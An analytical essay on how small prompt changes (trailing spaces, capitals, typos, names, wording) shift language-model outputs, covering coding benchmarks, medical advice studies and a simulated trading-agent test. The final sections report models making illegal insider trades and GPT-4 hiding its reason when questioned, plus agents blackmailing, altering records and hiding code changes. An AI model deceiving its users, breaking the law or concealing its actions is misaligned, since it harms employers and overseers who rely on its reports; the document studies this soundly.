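If a prompt ends in "carbon", the model can continue with " dioxide", a token that includes the space, as it did in training. Adding a space to the end of the prompt means the next token should be "dioxide" without a space. That sequence was rare in training because the tokeniser normally joins a space to the word after it. A separate space token usually came before something else, such as more spaces or, in some tokenisers, a number. The model may therefore add a second space or write something other than "dioxide", even though it would have completed the sentence correctly without the extra space.

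Software can repair this by deleting the lone space from the end of the prompt and restricting the model's first token to those that begin with a space. The model can then generate " dioxide" as a single token, as in its training text. The first token restores the deleted space, so the visible text stays the same, and generation continues without restrictions. Scott Lundberg and Marco Tulio Ribeiro described this repair in 2023 as "token healing".

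The repair requires control over which tokens the model may choose, and backing up one token may not be enough if the awkward ending covers several. Someone without that control can usually delete the trailing space instead. Chat systems mostly avoid the problem because they place a marker after the user's message, and the model starts its reply after that marker. The problem remains for base models, tools that complete half-written code, and prompts that supply the first words of the reply.

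### Nine endings for the same programming problems

In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such endings can hurt performance. They removed any spaces or line breaks from the end of each of the 164 HumanEval prompts, then added one of eight endings or nothing. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models they had trained on Python code, using greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

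The first model used an ordinary tokeniser. The second worked on bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. An English letter or a space is one byte, and a space is the same byte wherever it appears, so a prompt can't stop in the middle of a token. The third, which Zheng and colleagues call proxy-trained, was trained on 90 per cent of its samples as tokens and 10 per cent as bytes, but was tested only on bytes.

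| Ending | Tokeniser-based | Byte-level | Proxy-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.15% | 27.44% | 31.71% |
| Space and line break | 0.61% | 26.83% | 32.32% |
| Line break | 3.05% | 26.83% | 34.15% |
| Line break and one space | 27.44% | 27.44% | 31.71% |
| Line break and two spaces | 26.83% | 28.05% | 32.32% |
| Line break and three spaces | 33.54% | 27.44% | 32.32% |
| Line break and four spaces | 25.61% | 27.44% | 32.32% |
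| Two line breaks | 0.00% | 28.05% | 31.10% |
| Line break and tab | 34.15% | 25.61% | 33.54% |

The tokeniser-based model solved 56 problems with no added ending and none with two line breaks. The byte-level model solved between 42 and 46 whatever the ending. The other two models' steady scores show that the endings didn't make the problems harder, even though indentation matters in Python.

The pattern also fits the token-boundary explanation. The body of a Python function starts on a new line, usually indented by four spaces. If the tokeniser normally joins the line break to the spaces after it, a prompt that ends in a bare line break stops partway through a token. Three spaces probably worked better than four because the fourth is usually in the same token as the first word of the line, as in " return".

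A tester whose prompts happened to end in a line break would have recorded a score of 3 per cent and concluded that the tokeniser-based model could hardly program. But this is a small base model with no chat training, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how a commercial assistant would respond.

A token covered 3.7 bytes on average, so the byte-level model processed much less code than the tokeniser-based model for roughly the same amount of computation. That may be why it solved fewer problems when the prompt had no added ending. The proxy-trained model made up some of the difference.

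Zheng and colleagues also used a broader test, ReCode, which rewrites programming problems without changing what the program must do. A model gets credit only if it solves all five variants of a problem. The tokeniser-based model fell from 32.9 to 14.9 per cent, the byte-level one from 26.2 to 18.7 and the proxy-trained one from 32.9 to 19.1. Changes to spacing and indentation produced the largest gap between the models, and the two that read bytes scored almost as well as on the original problems. Changes to the syntax of the code hurt all three, so reading bytes protected mainly against changes of format.

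Byte-level models still distinguish capital letters from lowercase ones, because "R" and "r" are different bytes. Such a model has to learn that "RUNNING" and "running" are the same word, though it receives both as sequences of seven bytes.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a paper mainly about using language models to grade schoolchildren's short answers, reports a less controlled test of added spaces in an appendix. Hardy added up to two spaces before or after a prompt, and the model generated very different documents with the settings unchanged. Hardy's summary does not mention repeated runs of an identical prompt, so the differences could be due to run-to-run variation rather than the spaces.

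Different wording is also weak evidence of harm. Even with greedy decoding, one changed token near the start alters the context for everything after it, so two documents can share few sentences and still make the same points. Zheng and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they ran the programs and counted how many worked.

### The distance between two prompts inside the model

The prompt-ending problem has a specific cause, but a general account of format sensitivity would have to cover other changes too. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Yang Liu and Chenhui Chu attempt one with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line. They apply it to the probability that a model gives to a chosen token, usually the letter of the correct option:

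|Δ log π(yₜ | h)| ≤ ‖∇ₕ log π(yₜ | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

- yₜ is the chosen token and π is the probability the model gives it.
- h₀ and h₁ are the model's internal representations of the two prompts at some layer, each a long list of numbers.
- Δh is h₁ − h₀, and ‖Δh‖ is the distance between the two representations.
- ∇ₕ log π is the gradient, which measures how quickly the log probability changes as each number in h changes.
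- The double bars mean length, the square root of the sum of the squares.

The left side is the change in log probability when one prompt replaces the other. It can be large only if the representations are far apart or small differences between them change the probability a lot.

Suppose h has just two numbers, the gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and Δh is (2, 0). The gradient's length is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the bound is their product, 1. The estimated change in log probability is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which would multiply the probability by about 1.8. Now let Δh be (4, −3). The distance is 5, so the bound rises to 2.5, but the estimated change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so a higher bound doesn't guarantee a larger change.

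Liu and Chu calculated the two factors for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, unlike an image classifier, whose layers tend to bring pictures of the same kind closer together.

The distances for the image classifier and the language model are not directly comparable. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled every representation to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They can't have done this for the language model, because the distance there is 70. If the language model's representations get longer from layer to layer, the distance will grow even when their directions are equally similar. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small distances,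 and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it introduces errors.

One study reports a single combined result for extra spaces, flipped letter case and other "orthographic" edits. Each prompt received one to three edits, which doubled a space, removed the space after a full stop, flipped the case of one letter or added a punctuation mark. In most model and dataset combinations, these edits changed the model's internal representation of the prompt less than typing errors did and more than paraphrases did. The researchers suggest that typing errors disrupt the tokens most, while a paraphrase that replaces a few words leaves most tokens unchanged. The result fits Romanou and colleagues' finding that padding usually hurt more than paraphrasing, but it measures distance inside the model, so it doesn't show that an extra space or a flipped letter changed any answers.

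Liu and Chu also tried removing the distance between the two prompts' internal states. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the other prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average gap in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three-quarters. A gap of 2.49 is a factor of about 12 in probability, and 0.73 is a factor of about 2. Liu and Chu take this as proof that the distance causes the sensitivity. The experiment does confirm, as expected, that the difference between the prompts passes through these internal states, but it doesn't explain why an extra space creates a large distance.

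### Rare text, and what tokens leave unexplained

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system trained to predict internet text will do better when the task, the input and the correct output are all likely in such text, even if likelihood should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one.

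The prompt-ending problem looks like a special case of this. A lone space followed by "dioxide" is rare in training because of how the tokeniser splits text, so an ordinary sentence becomes an unusual input. But the cipher result is about unlikely answers, and it doesn't show that every rare format lowers accuracy. Text entirely in capitals is much rarer than ordinary text, yet it barely changed the scores in Dillitzer and colleagues' study. In Su and colleagues' tests, a delimiter's frequency in a sample of training data did not predict how well it worked.

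Tokenisation explains the prompt-ending results well, since the same endings had little effect on models that read bytes. It probably also explains much of the tokeniser-based model's trouble with spacing and indentation in ReCode. It can also cause scoring errors, because "A" and " A" are different tokens. Software that looks up the probability of one when the model is about to write the other may record the wrong answer.

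Tokenisation is a poor explanation for several other effects. An exclamation mark and a hash sign are usually one token each, so the large differences between them as delimiters are unlikely to come from splitting words into more pieces. A capitalised answer stands out because the text around it is in lower case, and it no longer stands out when everything is in capitals. Tokenisation by itself also doesn't explain why adding a space after a double colon helped on one of Sclar and colleagues' tasks while removing it helped on another.

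Running FormatSpread on Zheng and colleagues' three models would show more directly how much of the sensitivity to separators, spacing and list styles comes from tokenisation. If the byte-level model's scores varied as much as the tokeniser-based model's, most of that sensitivity would have to come from something else.

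## Patient messages with altered style, and how clinicians compare

Most of the tests so far used neatly typed benchmark questions. Patients who write to a clinic may type in capitals, misspell words or paste in text with stray spaces. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (FAccT conference, June 2025) tested whether such details change models' medical advice.

After removing cases in which gender clearly matters, such as ovarian and prostate cancer, the researchers used 61 cases from OncQA, a set of cancer patients' records and questions written by GPT-4, and 147 from r/AskaDocs, a set of real posts to a medical forum on Reddit. GPT-4, Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Palmyra-Med, a 20-billion-parameter medical model, all released in 2023 or 2024, wrote free-form advice in the role of the doctor. Llama-3-8B then read the advice and recorded whether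 it told the patient to manage at home, whether it recommended a clinic visit, and whether it called for a test, referral or other medical resource.

The researchers edited each message in nine ways. Here are five of the edits, applied to an invented message.

```
Original     My left knee has been swollen since Monday. Should I see a doctor?
Whitespace   My left knee has been swo  llen since Monday. Should I see a d octor?
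Typos        My left kneFe has been swollen since Mondqy. Should I see a doctor?
Capitals     MY LEFT KNEE HAS BEEN SWOLLEN SINCE MONDAY. SHOULD I SEE A DOCTOR?
Uncertain    I think my left knee has maybe been swollen since Monday. Should I see a doctor?
Colourful    Wow, my left knee has been really swollen since Monday! Should I see a doctor?
```

The other four edits were putting everything in lower case, turning full stops into exclamation marks, swapping the patient's gender, and removing it. Llama-3-8B made the edits to tone and gender, and the rest were made with simple rules.

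The whitespace rule inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5 per cent of positions, including inside words. The average OncQA case grew from 115 to 123 words, presumably because a split word counts as two. This is a harsher edit than Tran's, which doubled the spaces between words, and it also breaks words into unusual tokens, though a person could still read the message easily.

### What extra spaces did to the advice

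Each model answered at temperature 0.7, so its advice could change even when the message didn't. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore ran the unedited messages again and subtracted this variation from their results. For example, if advice changed in 10 per cent of cases on a repeat and in 16 per cent after an edit, the effect of the edit would be 6 percentage points. The table gives these effects for advice on managing at home.

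| Edit | Advice changed in either direction | Advice switched to managing at home | Switched when doctors thought the patient needed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
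| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Extra whitespace changed the advice about half as often as colourful language did. Switches to managing at home made up 3.6 of the 6.4 points, so the other 2.8 must have been switches away from it. The extra spaces therefore made this advice less consistent without pushing it strongly in one direction. The 3.6 figure is rough, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

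The results for clinic visits were more one-sided. Whitespace raised the total rate of changed advice by only 0.9 points but raised the rate at which models withdrew a recommended visit by 4.0 points, so changes in favour of a visit must have become rarer. For tests and referrals, the only statistically significant effect was a 1.6-point rise in how often models withdrew one that doctors thought the patient needed.

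MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* (2025) reported that all nine edits increased self-management suggestions by 7 to 9 per cent, but that figure covers changes in either direction. The paper gives an average rise of 4.6 points in switches to managing at home, although the nine figures in its table average 3.8. The article also says typos made models more likely to advise against seeking care, but the 1.0-point rise for typos was not statistically significant, and most of the extra changes after typos were towards more care.

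Gourabathina and colleagues found that the edits did not change overall accuracy, but the models more often withheld care that a patient needed. Other errors must therefore have become less common. As with benchmarks, the average can hide such changes. The direction of the error matters here because missing a necessary visit is usually worse than recommending an unnecessary one.

Running the models at temperature 0 should have given a cleaner test, but it doesn't help to settle how much the spaces mattered, because the paper gives two accounts of the results that can't both be right. The paper reports that edits changed 24 per cent of recommendations, assuming that unedited messages would always produce the same advice. Its table gives 24.0 per cent for the unedited messages themselves and 24.6 per cent for those with extra whitespace.

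In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about a treatment in positive or negative terms, such as whether it works or does not work. Two responses to the same question reached the same conclusion 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for responses to opposite framings. Opposite framing therefore lowered agreement by 4.2 points, a little less than the effect of whitespace or capitals on advice to manage at home, though the studies measured different things. Run-to-run variation was much larger, with nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreeing when the question was identical.

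### Diagnosis in conversation

Gourabathina and colleagues also measured diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology. They gave each one to the models as a written case, a short or long conversation between a simulated patient and doctor, or a summary of the conversation. Extra whitespace lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on the written cases and 9.1 points on the long conversations.

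They conclude that conversation amplifies the problem, but their average losses over all seven edits in this test were almost the same, 7.5 points for written cases and 7.6 for long conversations. The losses also varied surprisingly little between edits. On written cases, they were 7.7 points for swapping the patient's gender, 7.0 for typos and 8.0 for capitals. Because such different edits had nearly the same effect, some other difference between the edited and unedited runs may explain part of the loss.

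### Unequal effects on patients

After the whitespace edit, the models made about 7 per cent more errors for female patients than for male patients. For most edits, they were also more likely to stop recommending a visit for women than for men, and more likely to be wrong in doing so. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but more of the changes for women were towards managing at home.

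The spaces carry no information about gender, so a gap of this kind would be hard to justify medically. However, the men and women in the data had different complaints, which could explain part of the gap, for instance if more of the women's symptoms were on the borderline between home care and a visit. A stronger test would compare male and female versions of each case with the same spaces added.

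Gourabathina and colleagues removed gender markers from patient messages and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The best model was right 55 per cent of the time, but the quality of advice still differed between patients a model took for men and those it took for women. The guess may influence the advice, or both may depend on the symptoms. In OncQA, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it took for women, so it may have been associating urgent cases with men.

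The study also links extra spaces and typos to patients with limited English or little experience of computers. The edits only crudely imitate how either group writes. Someone writing in a second language is more likely to choose the wrong tense than to put a capital F in the middle of "knee". The results don't measure how models treat messages from these patients, but they give a reason to test it.

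### Which edits a doctor could reasonably react to

A space in the middle of "swollen" has no bearing on a patient's knee, and the same is usually true of writing in all lower case. The other edits could be clinically relevant. A patient who writes in capitals may be frightened or may have left caps lock on. Typos usually result from haste, but a sudden inability to write clearly can be a symptom of a stroke. A patient who sounds unsure about when a pain began has given a less reliable history.

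Gender can matter too, even after the researchers removed the obvious cases. In one of their example posts, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent strokes. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score doctors have widely used to estimate stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat, adds a point for women.

So the whitespace and lower-case results are the clearest evidence of a fault. Colourful language has a larger effect, but some of that may be a reasonable response to apparent distress. We would need to know how doctors respond to the same messages to tell how much.

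### How clinicians judged edited cases

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected such judgements. It started with 200 cases, 50 each from OncQA and r/AskaDocs and 100 from the exam and dermatology set. For the first two sources, Llama-3-8B swapped or removed the patient's gender or made the language uncertain or colourful. For the third, GPT-4 turned each case into a conversation and then a summary. With the originals, this made 800 texts.

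Three people judged each text, answering yes or no to the same three questions about managing at home, visiting a clinic and using medical resources. The judges were 36 American medical students, about a third of them in their first two years, though the paper calls them clinicians. No student saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4, two Llama models and a 70-billion-parameter Palmyra-Med answered the questions three times per text.

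The models were far more cautious than the students. They almost always recommended tests or referrals. They almost never recommended managing at home, which the students recommended about 37 percentage points more often on average.

*MedPerturb* concludes that edits to gender and tone affected the models more than the people. The conclusion rests on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original case tells you about the answer to the edited one:

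MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the edited version, and the sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. The researchers read a high value as a sign of stable decisions, but the value also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose students say yes to 25 of 50 original cases, and an edit changes ten answers, five from yes to no and five from no to yes. Their mutual information is 0.19. A model that says yes to one case and no to the other 49, and never changes an answer, has a mutual information of 0.10, so by this measure it looks less stable than the students. A model that always said no would score zero.

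On two of the three questions, the real models gave nearly the same answer to almost every case, so their low scores there are poor evidence that the edits affected them. The share of changed answers would have been a better measure, but the paper reports it only for conversations and summaries.

This table gives the percentage of cases in which most students and most models gave the same answer about managing at home.

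| Source | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Uncertain tone | Colourful tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OncQA | 38 | 44 | 44 | 54 | 94 |
| r/AskaDocs | 54 | 50 | 42 | 62 | 84 |

On OncQA, three of the four models almost never recommended managing at home, so agreement of 38 per cent implies that most students recommended it in roughly 62 per cent of the original cases. With colourful language, agreement of 94 per cent implies that they did so in roughly 6 per cent. Different students judged each version, so some answers would have changed anyway, but ordinary disagreement wouldn't produce such a large shift in one direction. The students apparently reacted strongly to the colourful messages, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that human recommendations stayed mostly consistent.

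They may have had good reason, because the edits changed more than the style. In one published example, a cancer patient feels lightheaded and nearly faints. In the colourful version, she adds that she is seriously worried and asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the uncertain version, she suggests low blood pressure as a cause and proposes drinking water. Colourful rewriting also lengthened the average OncQA case from 108 to 159 words.

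The gender edits had smaller effects. Inferred the same way, the share of OncQA cases in which students recommended managing at home was about 56 per cent when the gender was changed or missing, compared with 62 per cent for the originals, a difference of three cases out of 50.

The paper classes conversations and summaries as "format" changes, but both alter the wording and can lose information. Summaries raised the students' recommendations to manage at home by more than 30 per cent and lowered their requests for tests and referrals by about 20 per cent. The models' average recommendations barely changed. Agreement on managing at home fell from 90 per cent with the original cases to 76 per cent with conversations and 64 per cent with summaries.

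It's not obvious that the models did better than the clinicians. The published summary of a man with an itchy rash leaves out his age and sex, and a good doctor might change a decision without those details. A model that orders tests for nearly everyone won't show such a change, whether or not it detects that details are missing.

The models did react to small changes in their instructions. Asking them to act as an oncologist instead of a physician changed between 2 and 16 per cent of their recommendations on OncQA, depending on the model and question. Asking all three questions at once changed between 11 and 21 per cent of recommendations across the whole dataset. These runs used temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

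In the MIT News article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on both papers, said follow-up work had found models "fragile to changes that human clinicians are not". MedPerturb, which came out in the same month, has no versions with extra spaces, typos or altered capitals, so it can't show that doctors ignore these changes. Doctors probably ignore a stray space, but neither paper tested this.

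### People and models given the same instructions

The students also disagreed with one another on unedited cases. Their Fleiss' kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4, about 0.12 lower on average than the models' agreement with each other on the gender and tone edits. Disagreement between people is different from a change caused by format, so a fair comparison between people and models has to separate the two.

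Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared people with language models outside medicine in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*. They asked both to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in a description of an event, using different versions of the instructions. Ten people judged each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. Each of the five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B and Falcon3-7B) gave 100 answers per text and version.

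Li and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the distance between answers to the original and changed instructions. It is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. For people, the distances were all about 0.3 or more, even when the only change was to add a word such as "or" between the options. Most of that distance is noise, because ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution. Significance tests better show whether an instruction affected people, so the table compares those tests with the average distance for the five models.

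| Change to the instructions | Models, offensiveness | Did people change? | Models, emotion | Did people change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different set of answer options | 0.47 | Yes | 0.42 | Yes |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.35 | Yes | 0.16 | No |
| Options in a different order | 0.27 | Yes | 0.21 | No |
| Options in capitals | 0.25 | No | 0.15 | No |
| Typos in the options | 0.23 | No | 0.25 | Yes |
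| Request to be careful | 0.09 | No | 0.07 | Yes |
| Changed conjunction | 0.06 | No | 0.03 | No |

New answer options changed the answers of both people and models on both tasks, which is unsurprising because someone choosing from six levels of offensiveness will answer differently from someone choosing from four. According to the paper's summary, typos and a reversed order of options affect people less than models, but each significantly changed people's answers on one of the two tasks.

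Capital letters separate the models from people most clearly. Putting the options in capitals had no significant effect on people in either task, while the models' distances ranged from 0.11 to 0.45 on offensiveness and from 0.04 to 0.20 on emotion. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models, changed least in both tasks. A model has to write its chosen option, so capitals change the tokens it produces as well as those it reads. With only ten people per text, the tests could have missed a small effect on people. Li and colleagues tested the changes in punctuation only on the models.

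The objection that people are inconsistent too is therefore fair when the instructions change the answer options, but much weaker when they only put the same options in capitals. People were also more sensitive than the models to a request to be careful, which significantly changed how people classified emotions but hardly affected any of the models.

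## Whether a simulated trader breaks the law

Some models now work as agents, meaning that software lets them carry out decisions, such as placing a trade, instead of only giving advice. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) tested whether superficial changes to a scenario affect whether an agent breaks the law. Their employer, a Dutch non-profit called the Aithos Foundation, published the study on its own website on 26 November 2025.

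The scenario comes from *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, which Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn released in 2023. A model plays Alpha, a trading agent at WhiteStone, a firm close to bankruptcy. Public data supports holding WhiteStone's shares in Linear Group. Alpha then receives a tip that Linear Group is about to announce a surprise merger, and a warning that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered a trade on inside information. The model can trade on the tip, which is illegal, or refuse. In the original study, GPT-4 often made the trade and hid the reason for it when questioned.

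Scheurer and colleagues also varied the pressure on the agent, its instructions about law-breaking and the risk of discovery. All three could reasonably affect a decision, and each changed how often the model broke the law. Henselmans and Prinzhorn instead changed details that should make no difference.

### Thirty-six versions of one dilemma

The longer version of their report, *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, describes 36 altered scenarios in nine sets of four. Some sets changed the name of the agent, manager, firm or stock. Others changed the punctuation and formatting, the wording of the sentences, or the whole text. Only the punctuation and formatting changes are strictly changes of format.

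Seven models faced each version 300 times, or 10,800 times in all, at a temperature of 0.7. They were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3-235B. The violation rate is the percentage of runs in which a model made the illegal trade.

Henselmans and Prinzhorn published an extract from one full rewrite. It replaces Linear Group with Vertex Holdings, raises the loss on the shares from 7 to 8 per cent, and tones down the tip from "The stock will skyrocket!" to "Stock should jump significantly!" It also renames the agent Gekko. Gordon Gekko is the insider trader in the 1987 film *Wall Street*, so the name might hint at what the agent is supposed to do. The researchers sensibly kept the other versions private to keep them out of training data, and offer them on request, so readers can't check from the report alone how many others contain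 such hints.

### Names, formatting and wording

The four models that broke the law were DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Across all versions of the prompt, Llama's highest and lowest violation rates were 88.7 percentage points apart. The gaps for DeepSeek and Mistral were at least 70 points.

Changing only the name of the firm had a large effect on Llama.

| Firm | Illegal trades in 300 runs | Violation rate |
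|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 265 | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 232 | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 159 | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 129 | 43.0% |

Chance can't explain these gaps. For WhiteStone and Meridian, the difference is 34.3 points. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such rates, is

√(0.773 × 0.227 / 300 + 0.430 × 0.570 / 300) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. The observed difference is about nine times as large. A difference of three standard errors would already be unusual if the two names had the same effect.

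To measure run-to-run variation, Henselmans and Prinzhorn also tested the original scenario in six rounds of 300 runs each. The rates varied far less between these rounds than between the altered versions. For a model with a true rate of 77.3 per cent, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6 percentage points over six rounds. Having more versions than rounds slightly favours the researchers' conclusion, but even over 36 versions chance would produce a spread of only about 10 points. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute has criticised many staged tests of misconduct for lacking control conditions, which the repeated rounds provided in this study.

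To compare the kinds of change, the researchers used Cramér's V. It is 0 if the violation rate is the same in every version. It is 1 if the model always trades in some versions and never in the others. When every version has the same number of runs and there are only two outcomes, it has a simple form:

V = (standard deviation of the rates) / √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the average violation rate. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gives values averaged over the four models that broke the law. The value was between 0.20 and 0.25 for both formatting and the firm's name, lower for the other names, and above 0.53 for wording. For a model that breaks the law half the time, a value of 0.20 to 0.25 means that the rates typically lie 10 to 12.5 percentage points from their average, and a value of 0.53 means about 27 points.

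On average, formatting therefore mattered about as much as the firm's name and less than half as much as wording. The four rates in the table give Llama a value of about 0.38 for the firm's name, so this well-known example shows a stronger effect than average.

Formatting and wording both had statistically significant effects on all four models, and Llama and DeepSeek responded significantly to all nine kinds of change. But with 1,500 runs in each comparison, an effect size of only 0.08 is significant, so the sizes are more informative. Henselmans and Prinzhorn call effects above 0.17 moderate and above 0.29 strong, but those thresholds suit a table with four possible outcomes. For a choice between trading and refusing, the usual thresholds are 0.3 and 0.5. By that standard, the average effect of formatting would be small to moderate and that of wording would be large.

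They also write that a comma can flip a model's ethical stance. The averages don't support that for formatting, since a shift of 10 or 12 points rarely turns a model that usually refuses to trade into one that usually trades. Changes in wording did produce such reversals.

Romanou and colleagues found the opposite on exam questions, where padding the prompt usually did more damage than paraphrasing it. One likely reason for the difference is that the wording changes altered much more of the text, as Henselmans and Prinzhorn acknowledge. Another is that a paraphrased exam question keeps the same correct answer, whereas a decision about a tip can depend on how reliable, urgent or risky the tip sounds.

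### The models that always refused

GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every version, although the shorter report describes their rates as "near-zero". A model with a true violation rate of 1 per cent would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. If a model made no illegal trades in all 10,800 runs, its average violation rate across these versions of the scenario is probably below 0.03 per cent.

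The firm's name may still affect the three models, because a test can easily miss such an effect in a model that almost always refuses. Changing Meridian to Phoenix raised Llama's violation rate by 45 points and its odds of breaking the law (violations divided by refusals) about tenfold, from 0.75 to 7.6. If the same change multiplied the odds by ten in a model with a violation rate of 0.01 per cent, that rate would rise only to 0.1 per cent, and a tester with 300 runs of each version would most likely see no violations either time.

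A stronger reason for caution is that all 36 versions describe the same crime. The scenario had been public for about two years, and developers may have trained their models to refuse it or similar ones. Henselmans and Prinzhorn say that these refusals alone don't show that the models are robust in general.

Libert and colleagues later tested nine models on three new scenarios in which either choice is defensible. One agent can stop a chemical leak against its instructions, another can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and a third can answer a question about data privacy or only provide a link. Each scenario had five paraphrases at each of five levels of seriousness, with 100 runs per combination. Changing the paraphrase changed how often a model made a given choice by up to 99 percentage points, though that was the largest of many comparisons and isn't typical.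 Doing well on one scenario did not predict doing well on another, and no model behaved coherently across all three.

Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing misconduct in its original tests of whether models would resort to blackmail. But when its researchers explored other simulated workplaces, they found agents altering records and hiding a change to code.

### Whether an unstable model has values

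*Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* concludes that "we need systems that have values at all" before anyone can discuss which values they should have. It also calls models unfit for any moral decision until they choose consistently across equivalent scenarios. Both claims go well beyond the evidence, since three of the seven models were consistent and the study used only one dilemma. They are more plausible for the other four. If a model's willingness to break the law falls by 45 points when the firm's name changes, the model can't be relied on to obey the law.

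Whether such a model lacks values depends partly on what counts as having them. Libert and colleagues require a coherent policy, meaning that the model's verdict stays the same unless the morally relevant facts change, and can change when they do. Llama fails the first requirement. But a model that responds to irrelevant details can also respond to relevant ones, as GPT-4 did when Scheurer and colleagues changed the pressure and the risk of discovery.

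Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Chat Bankman-Fried?*, a Bank of Italy study. They asked models to play the head of a financial company who could use customers' assets to repay the company's debts. The models' willingness to do this varied greatly, but they responded to risk, expected profit and regulation in the directions economic theory predicts. In an accompanying post, *Chat Bankman-Fried*, the researchers suspect that most of the models treat breaking the law as one more drawback to weigh against the benefits. Such a model would have preferences, but not the firm commitment to the law that most employers would want.

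This suggests a less drastic explanation, in which the model has a weak preference and the scenario puts it near a tipping point. Small influences then decide the outcome, as they do when two tokens are nearly tied. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier study of the same scenario by the same researchers, gives this some support. It found that moderate randomness made two of the models break the law much more often. DeepSeek's violation rate rose from about 3 per cent at temperature 0 to about 50 per cent at 0.5, and Qwen's rose from about 3 to about 25 per cent. Mistral fits less well, because its violation rate was high at temperature 0 and fell as the temperature rose.

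*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Deleting a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. Most of this could be run-to-run variation, since the models' verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of unedited dilemmas changed when the test was repeated. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts.

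The verdict changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases. The more inconsistent a model was on an unedited dilemma, the more often edits changed its verdict, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models. A tipping point would produce this pattern, because edits should matter most where the model was already undecided. But none of the edits changed only the format, so the study doesn't show how commas or capitals would affect the same verdicts.

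A tipping point explains the effect of the firm's name better than the effect of the wording. When a model is about equally likely to choose either option, a modest influence can change the odds tenfold. But Llama's violation rate went from about zero with one wording to nearly 89 per cent with another, so its odds changed by a factor of at least several hundred. If its underlying preference stayed the same, some of the rewrites must have had a very strong influence, perhaps because they changed something that the model treats as relevant.

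Models might also recognise the scenario. All four models that broke the law did so more often in the original version than, on average, in the altered ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected safety training to make models more careful with a well-known test. They suggested that the original might contain subtle cues that encourage the trade, or that models had learned the misconduct from the published paper. Scheurer and colleagues had included a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter a document out of training data, but developers may not have used it.

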